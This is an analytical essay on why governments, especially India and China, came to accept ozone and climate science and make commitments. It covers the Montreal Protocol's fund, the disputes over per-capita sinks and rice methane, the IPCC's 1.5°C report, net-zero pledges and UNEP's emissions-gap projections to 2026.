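The United States sent no official delegation to the UN climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Democratic lawmakers and governors, whose party had just won control of Congress, went anyway. They promised that the country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility" (Volcovici, 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*). Yassamin Ansari, one of the 18 visiting members of the House of Representatives, admitted that trust had suffered and predicted that the United States would not resume a leading role until a Democratic president took office in 2029.

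Returning to the Paris Agreement will be harder for the United States than it was in 2021. Only members of the climate convention can belong to the agreement, and the American exit from the convention is due to take effect on 27 February 2027. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, under a Republican president, and lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin on the basis of that vote or would need a new one. Other governments also have to consider how far to rely on an American pledge that may last only until the presidency next changes party.

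## How China and India came to accept the science while disputing who should pay

Early in the ozone negotiations, an Indian diplomat told Benedick that depletion was a "rich man's problem" and needed a "rich man's solution". India then made less than half a per cent of the world's CFCs. It skipped the 1985 Vienna conference and sent only an observer to Montreal in 1987. Today China and India both accept that CFCs destroy ozone and that people are warming the planet, but their views on who should pay have changed much less.

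### Why India stayed out of the ozone treaty

Rajan (1994) reports in *India and the North-South Politics of Global Environmental Issues* that Indian officials tended to dismiss skin cancer from ozone loss as "the white man's problem". Senior scientists wanted more data. In February 1989 A. P. Mitra, the government's chief scientific adviser on ozone, said that controls in India would have "only moral and promotional value". India made 0.003 kilograms of CFCs per person, a hundredth of the amount the Montreal Protocol allowed developing countries.

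A former consultant to the environment ministry told Rajan that the lack of data was a convenient excuse. The consultant said some scientists were worried, but their seniors didn't want to alarm the public or take the blame for diverting scarce money. If so, India officially expressed more doubt than its scientists had.

India and China also had industrial reasons to stay out of the Montreal Protocol. India made about 7,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1989, could have made 15,000, and used about 80% of its output for refrigeration and air conditioning. Meadows, an American environmental writer, noted that Indian use was growing by 30% a year and that China planned to supply 200 million households with refrigerators. The two countries could have undone everyone else's cuts, which gave them a strong bargaining position.

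### What changed the choice to join

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to make their cuts, but its limits on trade with non-members surprised the Indian government. At the London conference of March 1989, India's environment minister, Z. A. Ansari, called the treaty's promises of technical help "delightfully vague" and demanded a global fund on the principle that the polluter pays. China wanted free access to the technology for making substitutes.

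In June 1990 governments agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries would pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of switching from CFCs to substitutes. The fund started with $160 million for three years, and another $80 million was to follow when more countries joined, particularly India and China. Rich and poor countries each got seven seats on its executive committee, and every decision needed a majority of both groups. The United States had opposed a separate fund until shortly before the meeting, partly because officials feared similar demands over global warming.

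These terms add two quantities to the rule for when a state acts alone. A state gains from joining if

p × D + t > c − m

where t is the trade it would lose by staying out and m is the money it would get from the fund. The second state in the earlier example, with D = 10 and c = 20, would not act alone even at p = 0.9. But if staying out costs it 5 in trade and the fund pays 10, joining is worth 14 and costs only 10. At p = 0.1 it would still refuse, since 6 is less than 10. If the fund pays the full 20, it gains by joining however little it believes the science.

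China joined in June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992. Maneka Gandhi, who had succeeded Ansari, said India had agreed because the developed countries accepted "all our conditions". She also said that India could not have held out for long and might later have had to sign without any concessions. Her first explanation is about m and her second is mainly about t.

India's public statements about the science had also changed. In August 1990 Gandhi told the upper house of Parliament, the Rajya Sabha (1990), that research had "conclusively" shown that CFCs deplete ozone. She added that the government was still considering its stand on the protocol. India therefore publicly accepted that CFCs were the cause almost two years before it joined, while its demands were still about money and technology. The better terms explain its decision to join more directly than the change in belief does.

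The science still limited what India could ask for. In 1989 India proposed exempting developing countries from all limits on their CFC use. Not even other developing countries supported this, and Rajan reports that they thought it might be improper given the evidence on ozone.

India received less from the fund than it had hoped. In 1997 its programme was estimated to cost $1.6 billion, while the fund had approved about $24 million over four years, according to Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol*. India later secured $82 million to end CFC production by 2010, of which $80 million was to go to the four producers (Down To Earth's *A case of myopia?*). Developing countries also gained a larger part in the treaty's work. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (Canan, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) describes technical committees that each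 had one leader from a developing country and one from a developed country, and ozone offices in 146 developing countries.

### Who owns the natural sinks

India's early doubts about climate change were similar. In July 1989 its government set up an expert committee, which found that the country had no database on the main greenhouse gases. That September the head of the meteorological department questioned whether climate change deserved so much attention without hard evidence.

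The dispute soon turned to responsibility. In 1990 the World Resources Institute (WRI), a research organisation in Washington, ranked India fifth among the world's greenhouse gas emitters. Agarwal and Narain, who ran the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, called the ranking "environmental colonialism" in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991). They objected mainly to how WRI divided among countries the oceans, forests and other natural sinks that remove these gases from the air.

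On WRI's figures, people emitted 31,100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and nature absorbed 17,500 million. WRI credited each country with absorption in proportion to its emissions, so the largest polluter got the largest share. Agarwal and Narain divided the absorption equally among the world's people instead. Their figures imply the following, in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide:

| | India | United States |
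|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 1,070 | 4,480 |
| Absorption credited by WRI | 600 | 2,520 |
| Excess on WRI's method | 470 | 1,960 |
| Absorption credited per person | 2,840 | 830 |
| Excess on the per-person method | None | 3,650 |

(Agarwal and Narain then let countries like India trade their unused shares, which reduces the final American figure.)

For all greenhouse gases, their method cut China's share of the world's excess from 6.4% to 0.57% and raised developed countries' share from 52.6% to 67%, according to India Environment Portal's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*. Both methods used the same emissions data and physics.

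Agarwal and Narain were right that WRI had presented an ethical choice as arithmetic. But their own method wrongly treats the sinks as a fixed yearly allowance. Oceans and plants absorb more carbon dioxide because past emissions have raised its concentration in the atmosphere, so a country that stays within its share today relies on sinks that other countries' pollution enlarged. Dividing the sinks by population is also an ethical choice, though it is easier to defend than rewarding countries for polluting.

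Agarwal and Narain also objected to some of WRI's data. WRI had used Brazil's forest loss in 1987, an exceptionally bad year, to represent the whole decade. For India it assumed a yearly loss of 1.5 million hectares, whereas the government's satellite survey found 47,500. They admitted that the government's figure might be far too low.

### Methane from rice fields

Microbes in flooded rice fields produce methane. The World Resources Institute extrapolated from measurements in Italy to estimate that Indian fields emitted 18 million tonnes a year. The IPCC's range was 7 to 49 million, and early Indian measurements suggested 3 to 9 million. Agarwal and Narain also objected to treating the "survival emissions" of subsistence farmers like the "luxury emissions" of motorists.

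Mitra led a campaign to measure methane emissions in Indian fields and found an average of about 4 million tonnes. Jairam Ramesh, a later environment minister, recalled that American and international bodies then adopted this figure (Zee News' *When Indian scientist disproved US data on methane emission*).

*Scientific basis for establishing country greenhouse gas estimates for rice-based agriculture* (Gupta, Sharma and colleagues, 2002) shows why foreign data could mislead. Fields that stayed flooded gave off 15.3 grams of methane per square metre over a growing season, while those that dried out several times gave off 2.2 grams. Air stops soil microbes from making methane, so an estimate depends heavily on how farmers manage water.

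The Indian figure also had weaknesses. A University of Calcutta team found high methane emissions from carbon-rich soils in the east and pointed out that most Indian data came from soils with little carbon, according to India Environment Portal's *High carbon in paddy fields questions India`s methane emission levels*. Rice is only one source of methane, and the Salata Institute (2024) ranks India second to China in total human-caused emissions of the gas.

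India did much of the persuading in this dispute. Its scientists improved the international estimate, and its government had good reason to distrust a global figure until someone had taken measurements in India.

### Common but differentiated responsibilities

The Indian government took up the per-person principle. In June 1991 its chief climate negotiator, Chandrasekhar Dasgupta, proposed that emissions per person in rich countries should fall until they met the rising level in poor ones. The average Indian's carbon dioxide emissions in 1989 contained 0.21 tonnes of carbon, compared with 5.34 tonnes for the average American. China supported the proposal. Saudi Arabia, which had high emissions and few people, vigorously opposed it, and most developed countries rejected it.

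A second argument is that money from rich countries is compensation for past emissions rather than aid. Carbon dioxide builds up over centuries, so much of today's warming comes from fuel that Europeans and Americans burned while they were getting rich. Agarwal also applied this reasoning to ozone, telling the Multinational Monitor (1994) that countries should share the atmosphere on the basis of "entitlement and liability". Rich countries have resisted any wording that might make them legally liable.

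Both sides accepted the phrase "common but differentiated responsibility", which came from an IPCC meeting in Sweden in August 1990. A draft referred to the "common responsibilities" of all countries, while developing countries wanted to name the "main responsibility" of rich ones. After the United States and Britain objected, the delegates settled on the compromise wording, as Rajan recounts, and it became a principle of the 1992 climate convention. An Indian negotiator can read it as assigning blame for past emissions, while an American can read it as meaning only that rich countries have more money.

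The per-person and historical arguments no longer lead to the same conclusion for China and India. The figures below are rounded UN estimates:

| | Greenhouse gases in 2024, billion tonnes | Tonnes per person | Share of all carbon dioxide, 1850–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 15.5 | 11 | 12% |
| India | 4.4 | 3 | 3% |
| United States | 5.9 | 17 | 20% |
| European Union | 3.2 | 7 | 12% |

India's emissions per person are less than half the world average. The average person in China now emits more than the average European, and China's share of historical emissions is as large as the European Union's, though China has about three times as many people. Agarwal and Narain's argument is therefore still a good one for India but has become much weaker for China.

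### Whether taking part builds trust

Many developing countries thought that Northern experts had dominated the IPCC's first report. At the 1990 meeting, India and others had a note added to the preface saying that the report gave the experts' assessment, not governments' positions. An IPCC committee confirmed that shortages of money, staff and information had kept developing countries from participating fully.

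Kandlikar and Sagar (1997), in *Climate Change Science and Policy*, argue that this imbalance matters even when the scientists are honest. Researchers from rich countries tend to choose questions that matter to rich countries, and other governments are unlikely to trust them to raise the questions that matter elsewhere. India spent a tiny fraction of what many industrialised countries spent on climate research, so it was also less able to check their results. The later published version, Sagar's *Climate Change Research and Analysis in India*, draws on detailed interviews.

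Frank Biermann's *Big Science, Small Impacts -- in the South?* examines the influence of international assessments on Indian policy. In this and related work, he found that Indian experts were more willing to accept an assessment if Indians had played a real part in it. But Myanna Lahsen, an anthropologist who worked in Brazil, found that Brazilian officials could distrust the IPCC even when Brazilians helped to write its reports, because they suspected that scientists with foreign training and contacts had absorbed foreign priorities.

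Participation therefore seems to help, but only if officials trust the scientists who take part. These studies rely largely on interviews, and a government that already trusts an assessment may also send more experts to it, so it is hard to say how much participation itself builds trust. India still raises the issue, most recently in the dispute over the seventh assessment's timetable.

### The glacier error and Chinese suspicion

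The IPCC's 2007 report on impacts said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued. This was physically implausible, since the larger glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and typically thin by less than a metre a year. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article.

In November 2009 Jairam Ramesh, India's environment minister, released a paper by V. K. Raina, a retired government geologist, who found no convincing evidence that warming was making Himalayan glaciers retreat abnormally. Rajendra Pachauri, the Indian chair of the IPCC, dismissed such arguments as "voodoo science". In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that its claim that the glaciers could disappear by 2035 was poorly substantiated, and expressed regret. The claim was in a long chapter but not in the summary, so government delegates had never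 negotiated it.

Ramesh was right about the date, but Raina's paper was too reassuring. Later measurements showed ice loss across most of the Himalayas, and a 2019 regional assessment projected that the wider mountain region would lose at least a third of its ice by 2100 even if warming were limited to 1.5°C. India stayed in the IPCC, and Ramesh promoted a network of Indian institutions to produce their own assessments. He seems to have doubted the IPCC's reliability on India more than the basic science of warming.

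China's objections combined doubts about the science with suspicion about its political use. In 2007 Chinese and Saudi delegates objected to the IPCC expressing "very high confidence" that warming was already affecting natural systems, and the published sentence gives no level of confidence. In January 2010 Xie Zhenhua, China's chief climate negotiator, said some scientists attributed the warming to natural cycles and that people should keep an "open attitude". A popular Chinese book that year called low-carbon policy a Western plot.

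Ding Zhongli, a vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, calculated that emissions limits proposed in rich countries would allow their citizens far larger emissions per person than Chinese citizens, and asked on television whether Chinese people counted as human. He also thought the effect of carbon dioxide on temperature was less certain than the IPCC did, but his complaint about fairness would stand even if the IPCC was right.

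### From national assessments to net-zero pledges

China's first climate assessment, published in December 2006, concluded that the climate was warming and warned of harm to farming and water supplies. Chinese scientists have co-chaired the IPCC's physical science group since the late 1990s. India published a full national assessment in 2020, which found that the country had warmed by about 0.7°C since the start of the twentieth century, mainly because of greenhouse gases.

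China did not promise to stop its emissions from growing until November 2014, when President Xi Jinping said they would peak around 2030. That was eight years after its first assessment, so accepting the science had not been enough. In the meantime, severe smog in Beijing in January 2013 had caused a public outcry, and the government had responded with limits on coal in the worst-affected regions. Chinese companies had also come to dominate the manufacture of solar panels.

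Both changes made climate policy more attractive, whatever officials thought of the IPCC. Closing a coal plant to clean the air also cuts carbon dioxide at no extra cost, although the two aims can conflict, because filters remove soot and sulphur but leave the carbon dioxide. A country that sells solar panels gains when others cut their emissions, much as DuPont stood to gain from selling substitutes for CFCs.

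In September 2020 Xi Jinping pledged that China would reach carbon neutrality before 2060. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, followed in November 2021 with a net-zero target for 2070. Both pledges were part of a worldwide trend, and neither required large immediate cuts in emissions.

The nearer targets are more informative. In September 2025 China pledged to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035, the first time it had promised an absolute reduction. India pledged in 2022 to reduce its emissions per unit of GDP to 45% below the 2005 level by 2030. If its economy grew by 6% a year from 2005 to 2030, it would become 4.3 times as large, so India could more than double its emissions and still keep the promise. India also pledged that half of its electricity generating capacity would be non-fossil by 2030. It reached that goal in 2025, though coal still generates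 most of its electricity.

The argument over money goes on. In November 2024 rich countries agreed to take the lead in raising $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035. Chandni Raina, an Indian negotiator, called the agreement an "optical illusion".

### Persuasion or new interests

Evidence seems to have changed what both governments said about physical causes. Within about eighteen months, India went from asking for more data on ozone to calling the link with CFCs conclusive, and it did so before securing any money. On climate, both governments endorsed national assessments that agreed with the IPCC on the main points, although they had good reason to want their own scientists to find otherwise. But these are public documents, and without cabinet papers like those from Britain, nobody can tell how dangerous ministers in Beijing or Delhi thought the risks were, or when they changed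 their minds.

Changes in China's and India's interests explain the timing of their commitments better than their acceptance of the science does. Both countries joined the ozone treaty after other countries had offered to pay, and China agreed to limit its emissions after smog and solar exports had given it more to gain from doing so. Neither government had to give up its view of who caused the problem to make these commitments.

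Those interests resulted partly from other countries' beliefs. Chinese solar companies grew quickly in the 2000s by selling to Germany, whose government subsidised solar power largely out of concern about the climate.

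## The 1.5°C report and the spread of net-zero targets

China and India made their net-zero pledges at a time when many other countries were doing the same. A net-zero target commits a country to removing, by a stated year, as much greenhouse gas as it emits. *Reframing the climate debate* (Van Coppenolle, Blondeel and Van de Graaf, 2022) counted 22 countries that had adopted or were considering such a target at the end of 2017, 24 a year later, and almost 150 by the end of 2021. The IPCC published its special report on 1.5°C of warming in October 2018, just before the number began to rise quickly. Of all the climate assessments, this report is probably the strongest candidate for having changed what governments promised.

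### A report that governments requested

Small island states had argued for years that 2°C of warming would be too dangerous for them. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Scientists had done much less research on 1.5°C than on 2°C, so governments also invited the IPCC to deliver a report on it in 2018. The panel accepted in April 2016. Governments therefore set the goal first and then asked scientists what it would involve, which reverses the linear model that Grundmann criticises.

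The summary of the special report, *Global Warming of 1.5 ºC* (Allen, Babiker and colleagues, 2018), compares the two levels of warming:

| | 1.5°C | 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Further decline of coral reefs | 70–90% | More than 99% |
| Arctic summers without sea ice | One per century | At least one per decade |
| Insect species that lose over half their range | 6% | 18% |
| Extra heat on extreme hot days in middle latitudes | About 3°C | About 4°C |
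| Fall in the yearly sea-fish catch, in one model | About 1.5 million tonnes | More than 3 million tonnes |

At 1.5°C the sea would also rise about 10 centimetres less by 2100 than at 2°C, exposing up to 10 million fewer people to the resulting risks. The report assigns high confidence to the coral figures but only medium confidence to many of the others.

The summary covers the damage, D in the rule p × D > c, much more fully than the cost, c. It reports that the most expensive emissions cuts would cost three to four times as much per tonne on a path to 1.5°C as on a path to 2°C. It does not estimate the total cost, because few researchers had studied it. A government could learn from the summary that the lower limit was safer, but not whether it was worth the cost.

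### From a temperature to a date

Carbon dioxide builds up in the air, so the highest temperature the planet reaches depends mainly on how much people emit in total before they stop. A limit on temperature therefore implies a limit on total emissions, which scientists call a carbon budget. At the start of 2018, the world was emitting 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. According to Allen and colleagues, it could emit another 420 billion tonnes from that point and still have a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C.

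If emissions fall to zero in a straight line, the total is half the starting rate multiplied by the number of years. The budget would therefore last 20 years:

½ × 42 × 20 = 420

That means zero emissions by 2038. For an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, the budget was 580 billion tonnes, which puts the date at about 2045. A different way of measuring past warming gives larger budgets and moves the two dates to about 2045 and 2054. The IPCC's models use more complicated paths. In the middle half of those that kept warming to about 1.5°C, net emissions reached zero between 2045 and 2055. The summary gives this as "around 2050", compared with around 2070 for 2°C.

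The date is uncertain because the budget could be 400 billion tonnes larger or smaller, depending on how strongly the climate responds. In the straight-line calculation, that difference moves the date by 19 years in either direction.

Governments could adopt a net-zero date much more easily than a temperature goal, because no country controls the global temperature. Farhana Yamin, a climate negotiator and campaigner, had started promoting net zero in 2013 for this reason. She thought the difference between 1.5°C and 2°C was too vague to explain to politicians or the public. A percentage cut also requires a base year, and countries choose base years that make their cuts look larger. In Van Coppenolle and colleagues' account of her argument, net zero reduces the dispute over fairness to who should get there first.

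Most rich countries settled that dispute in their own favour by adopting the global net-zero date of 2050 as their own. If India takes until 2070, other countries have to reach net zero before 2050 for the world to meet that date. The IPCC's date also applied only to carbon dioxide, and the IPCC did not divide the remaining carbon budget among countries.

### The dispute over "welcoming" the report

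Two months after the report came out, governments met in Katowice, Poland, for the yearly climate summit. The chair of the summit's scientific committee proposed a text that "noted" the report and welcomed its authors' efforts. On 8 December the Maldives, speaking for the small island states, asked the committee to welcome the report itself. The least developed countries, the European Union, Norway, Canada, South Africa and others agreed, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 8 December 2018* (2018).

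Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the original wording. The campaign site REDD-Monitor transcribed the exchange in *A storm in a Katowice tea cup* (2018). The Russian delegate thought it was enough to note the report. The Saudi delegate complained of "a war between 'welcome' and 'note'" and argued mostly about procedure. The American delegate pointed out that accepting the report in the IPCC "does not imply endorsement of the specific findings".

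After more than an hour of talks, the chair offered to drop the sentence that noted the report and keep only the text welcoming the authors' efforts. The European Union, the Maldives, Colombia and Ethiopia refused, so the committee postponed the subject to its next session. A week later, the full summit agreed to welcome the report's "timely completion" and invite countries to use the information in it, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–15 December 2018* (2018) records.

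The committee took the report up again in Bonn in June 2019. Saudi Arabia led a group of oil and gas producers that wanted the text to stress the "risks and uncertainties" of the report's methods, according to Climate Home News' *UN report on 1.5C blocked from climate talks*. In its final conclusions (UNFCCC, *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Special Report on Global Warming of 1.5 °C*, 2019), the committee called the report the "best available science" and declared its work on it finished. An earlier UNFCCC draft had asked for two workshops on the findings, but the final version left them out.

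All four objectors had allowed the IPCC to approve the summary that October. Van Coppenolle and colleagues write that line-by-line approval means all member states agree with the content, but the American statement contradicts this. The four countries may have doubted the findings, or accepted them but feared what others would demand once the summit had endorsed them. All four export oil, which gave them a motive for either position.

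### How many countries, and how firm the targets are

The countries with targets at the end of 2021 produced 89% of the world's carbon dioxide. Those that adopted targets before the report were mostly small emitters. New Zealand, Norway and Costa Rica pledged carbon neutrality in 2007, and Iceland, the Maldives, Ethiopia, the Marshall Islands and Portugal had followed by 2016. Together these eight produce about 1% of world emissions. In May 2026, Net Zero Tracker, a research project that follows the pledges, counted 140 countries with targets, covering about 74% of emissions, according to *US and Iran Stand Alone as World’s Only Major Polluters* (2026). The loss of the United States accounts for most of the fall in coverage since 2021.

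These totals include countries that have only proposed a target. A stricter count for October 2021, in CCPI's *Net zero targets gain substantial global support*, found 59 countries with about 63% of emissions. The table separates laws from weaker commitments, using Van Coppenolle and colleagues for 2022 and ECIU's *Net Zero Scorecard* (2026) for 2026:

| Status of target | May 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
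| In law | 35 | 35 |
| In a policy document | 44 | 63 |
| Only declared or proposed | 66 | 37 |

(The European Union's climate law also binds its members, and counting all of them raises the 2026 figure for laws from 35 to 50.)

Many governments have turned announcements into official policy, though fewer have passed laws. Even a law can leave important details unspecified. In 2022, only about 40% of the countries with targets included all greenhouse gases, and more than three-quarters had not specified whether they would buy offsets, which are credits for cuts made elsewhere. Hale (2023) reports that only 5–10% of net-zero targets, including those of companies and cities, had every feature analysts look for, such as a plan and limits on offsets.

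### Whether the report caused the rush

Britain offers some of the clearest evidence that scientific assessment brought states to share beliefs about risk. A week after the 1.5°C report came out, ministers asked their statutory advisers, the Climate Change Committee, whether to tighten the national target of an 80% cut in emissions by 2050. The committee recommended net zero in May 2019, and Parliament adopted it in June. In 1988 the government had similarly taken its 85% target for CFCs from a scientific report. But the committee also found that, because technology had become cheaper, net zero would cost no more than Parliament had in 2008 expected the 80% cut to cost. Either the new evidence of damage or the lower cost estimate could therefore have persuaded ministers.

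The idea of net zero predates the report. The IPCC's fifth assessment had already connected temperature limits to carbon budgets and near-zero emissions. In the Paris Agreement, governments had promised a "balance" between emissions and removals in the second half of the century, and 19 countries formed a Carbon Neutrality Coalition in 2017. Within two months of the report, the European Commission proposed climate neutrality by 2050, but European leaders had already asked it for a long-term strategy the previous March.

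The report's more distinctive contribution was the year 2050, which most governments chose. Their choice is weaker evidence than Britain's 85%, because 2050 is a round number that campaigners and companies were already using. A 2014 UN negotiating text had also listed net zero by 2050 among several options. But under the looser limit of 2°C, emissions in the models reached zero only around 2070. Without the report, many governments would probably have adopted net-zero targets anyway, but with later or vaguer dates.

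Summits explain the timing of the pledges better than the report does. In mid-2019 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to bring plans for net zero by 2050 to a meeting in September, where 66 of them joined an alliance for that goal. Countries announced five new targets in the 20 days before 27 October 2021, according to ECIU's *Net zero targets are becoming mainstream in G20 governments and business* (2021). No scientific discovery explains this cluster, which came just before the Glasgow summit. *The net zero wave* (2024), a study of national and company targets from 2015 to 2023, also finds that adoption closely followed such international campaigns. But the 2050 date Guterres asked for was the one in the IPCC's report, so the summits may have spread the report's influence as well as adding their own.

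The youth protests also gave politicians a reason to act that had little to do with reading the science, though the protesters' demands came partly from the science. Greta Thunberg began her school strike in August 2018, two months before the report, and millions of people joined climate strikes in September 2019. When the US Congress invited her to testify that month, she submitted the special report instead of a statement of her own.

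Falling costs probably made governments more willing to promise net zero. The IPCC later calculated that the cost of solar power fell by about 85% between 2010 and 2019. But the decline was gradual, so it does not explain why so few countries had targets in 2018 and so many had them three years later. It may help explain which countries went furthest. *Climate ambition explained*, a machine-learning study of national pledges, lists the share of renewable energy and income from oil and gas among the traits that best predict a country's ambition.

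Governments also copied one another. Japan and South Korea announced 2050 targets within about five weeks of China's pledge in September 2020. *Does Subnational Climate Action Trigger a Tipping Point?* (Hsu, Manya and Goyal, 2026) is the best statistical study of adoption so far. It uses data on pairs of countries over time to estimate how likely a government was to adopt a target, allowing for its own characteristics and the influence of similar countries. A national target was more likely where cities and regions with their own targets already covered more of the country's people, economy or emissions. The likelihood rose steadily, with no threshold at which it jumped.

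Local targets may not have caused the national ones, since public concern about the climate would produce both. A study of this kind also cannot isolate the effect of the IPCC's report, because it compares countries that adopted targets early with countries that adopted them late or never, and the report reached all of them on the same day.

Saudi Arabia and Russia are the best reason to doubt that the pledges reflect a change in belief. Both refused to welcome the report in 2018, but in 2021 both announced net-zero targets for 2060. That same year the Saudi energy minister dismissed the International Energy Agency's plan for reaching net zero by 2050 as coming from "La La Land", so the IPCC had probably not persuaded him. According to *The net zero wave*, countries that adopted targets late tended to have weaker ones, as one would expect if many of them joined mainly to avoid standing out.

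The special report very probably influenced the wording and dates of the pledges. But a distant promise puts very little burden on the leader who makes it, because later governments will have to make most of the cuts. The pledges are therefore weak evidence of how dangerous each government thought warming was. Governments' plans for the next decade, which put more of the burden on current leaders, have lagged well behind the pledges.

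### The American exit and the end of the 1.5°C limit

President Biden had promised net zero by 2050, but Congress never put the target into law, so the second Trump administration could drop it without a vote. That decision was the main reason the number of countries with targets fell to 137 in September 2025, according to NewClimate Institute's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025). Other governments did not follow in large numbers, and two-thirds of the remaining targets were in law or official policy.

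Laws are harder to abandon, though a new majority can repeal them. In October 2025 Britain's Conservatives promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which contains the 2050 target they had introduced in government.

In 2026 UN officials conceded that the world can no longer keep warming below 1.5°C. They now hope to stop it at about 1.8°C and then lower it by removing carbon dioxide from the air, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026).

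Net-zero targets still make sense without the 1.5°C limit, because reaching net-zero carbon dioxide would roughly halt warming at whatever level it had reached, though it would not bring the temperature back down. The IPCC's sixth assessment estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45°C. If removing a tonne cools the planet as much as emitting one warms it, cooling by 0.3°C would mean removing about 670 billion tonnes, or sixteen years of emissions at the 2018 rate. Allen and colleagues had already warned that removing even several hundred billion tonnes might not be feasible or sustainable. Only a few countries, such as Denmark, have promised to remove more than they emit.

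## Why governments accept the findings and still pledge too little

Governments' plans for the next ten years are much weaker than their net-zero targets. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projected that the world would be about 2.6°C warmer by 2100 if every country met its pledges, and 2.8°C warmer under current policies, as ABC News reported. UNEP wants emissions to fall by 18% by 2030 and 69% by 2040. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), the pledges would cut them by only 5–8% by 2030. Nearly all the governments that made these pledges belong to the IPCC, whose summaries describe how much harm such warming would do.

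### How a country makes its pledge

Members of the Paris Agreement must submit a nationally determined contribution (NDC) every five years. Each NDC is supposed to go further than the last, but countries have no legal obligation to achieve their targets. No other government has to approve a country's target, and the agreement's compliance committee cannot impose penalties. Even the deadline has little force. Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, report that 95% of countries missed the February 2025 deadline for pledges covering the period to 2035.

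A country's environment ministry usually estimates where emissions are heading and what further measures could achieve. Other ministries, such as finance, energy and agriculture, then argue over how much to promise, and the cabinet or head of government decides. Much of this bargaining is about c, the cost in the rule p × D > c. A finance minister can accept everything in an IPCC summary and still object to the cost of replacing coal plants.

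Countries also choose the form of their pledges. The European Union promises a cut from its 1990 emissions, China a cut from a peak whose size it has not announced, and India a cut in emissions per unit of GDP. Many developing countries make one pledge to meet on their own and a larger one that depends on money from abroad.

### From a pledge to a temperature

To project warming, researchers first convert each pledge into tonnes of emissions. This often requires an economic forecast. A country that promises to reduce its emissions per unit of GDP by 20% over ten years can emit about 8% more at the end of that period than at the start if its economy grows by 3% a year, but 43% more if it grows by 6%.

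The researchers add up the countries' emissions and extend the total to 2100. The current round of pledges ends in 2035, so they have to make an assumption about the following 65 years, usually that governments will keep up a similar level of effort. They then run a climate model many times, varying how strongly the planet responds to greenhouse gases.

UNEP's headline figures are levels that warming has a 66% chance of staying below, not central estimates. *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (Jendrischik, 2026) puts that level at 2.8°C under current policies, with a 10% chance of warming exceeding 3.4°C. Warming would also continue after 2100.

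### The 2025 and 2026 reports compared

The 2025 figures below come from a press release published by NewClimate Institute (2025), except the shortfalls in tonnes, which are in Global Issues' *Deliver Emission Cuts, or Risk Locking the World Into ‘Catastrophic Warming’* (2025). Most of the 2026 figures are in UNEP's executive summary, which Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces in part.

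| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Warming by 2100 if countries meet their pledges | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6°C |
| Warming by 2100 under current policies | 2.8°C | 2.8°C |
| Pledged cut by 2035 | About 15% from 2019 | 11–15% from 2025 |
| Cut needed by 2035 for 1.5°C | 55% from 2019 | 45% from 2025 |
| Cut needed by 2035 for 2°C | 35% from 2019 | 24% from 2025 |
| Shortfall in 2035 for 1.5°C | 23 billion tonnes | 16 billion tonnes |
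| Shortfall in 2035 for 2°C | 12 billion tonnes | 6 billion tonnes |

UNEP's estimate of how far pledges fall short of the cuts needed for 1.5°C shrank by 7 billion tonnes only because UNEP changed the emissions path it compares them with. UNEP had assumed that emissions would start falling around 2020, but they rose. It now uses a path on which cuts begin in 2025 and warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C before returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Measured against the older path, the shortfall would have grown to 25 billion tonnes.

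The new path still requires cuts averaging 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2035. That is more than the roughly 5% fall in carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels in 2020, when governments closed much of the world economy during the pandemic.

UNEP attributes the higher projection for pledges to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to revised estimates of past emissions. The 2025 report put 2024 emissions at 57.7 billion tonnes, and the 2026 report implies about 58.5 billion. Although the number of countries with new pledges grew from 60 to about two-thirds of the total, Renewable Matter's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* notes that the pledges submitted since the previous report barely changed expected warming.

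The outlook has improved since governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. Pledges at that time implied warming of 3–3.5°C, according to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). Projected warming under current policies has since fallen from just under 4°C to just under 3°C, according to UNEP's *排出ギャップ報告書2025* (2025), a Japanese translation of the report's summary. The agreement may have helped, but cheaper technology has helped too, since solar power has spread about seven times faster than forecasters expected. *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from Climate Action Tracker, a research group that rates governments' policies, concludes that progress has stalled for the past five years.

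### Weak pledges and broken ones

Governments could fall short by promising too little or by breaking their promises. The projections allow a rough estimate of how much each contributes. Current policies lead to 2.8°C of warming, which is 1.0–1.1°C above the 1.7–1.8°C peak on UNEP's new path. Keeping every pledge would remove 0.2°C of this gap. The other 0.8–0.9°C, about four-fifths of the gap, would remain because the pledges are too weak.

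By Climate Action Tracker's estimates, broken promises appear to matter even less. The group projects 2.7°C of warming under current policies and 2.6°C if countries meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, a difference of 0.1°C. All these figures are rounded, so the exact proportions are uncertain, but both groups find that weak pledges account for much more of the warming than broken promises do.

This does not mean that governments are good at keeping difficult promises, because a country that promises almost nothing can easily meet its pledge. Some targets would allow higher emissions than the country's existing policies are likely to produce, and in those cases Climate Action Tracker bases its projection on the policies instead.

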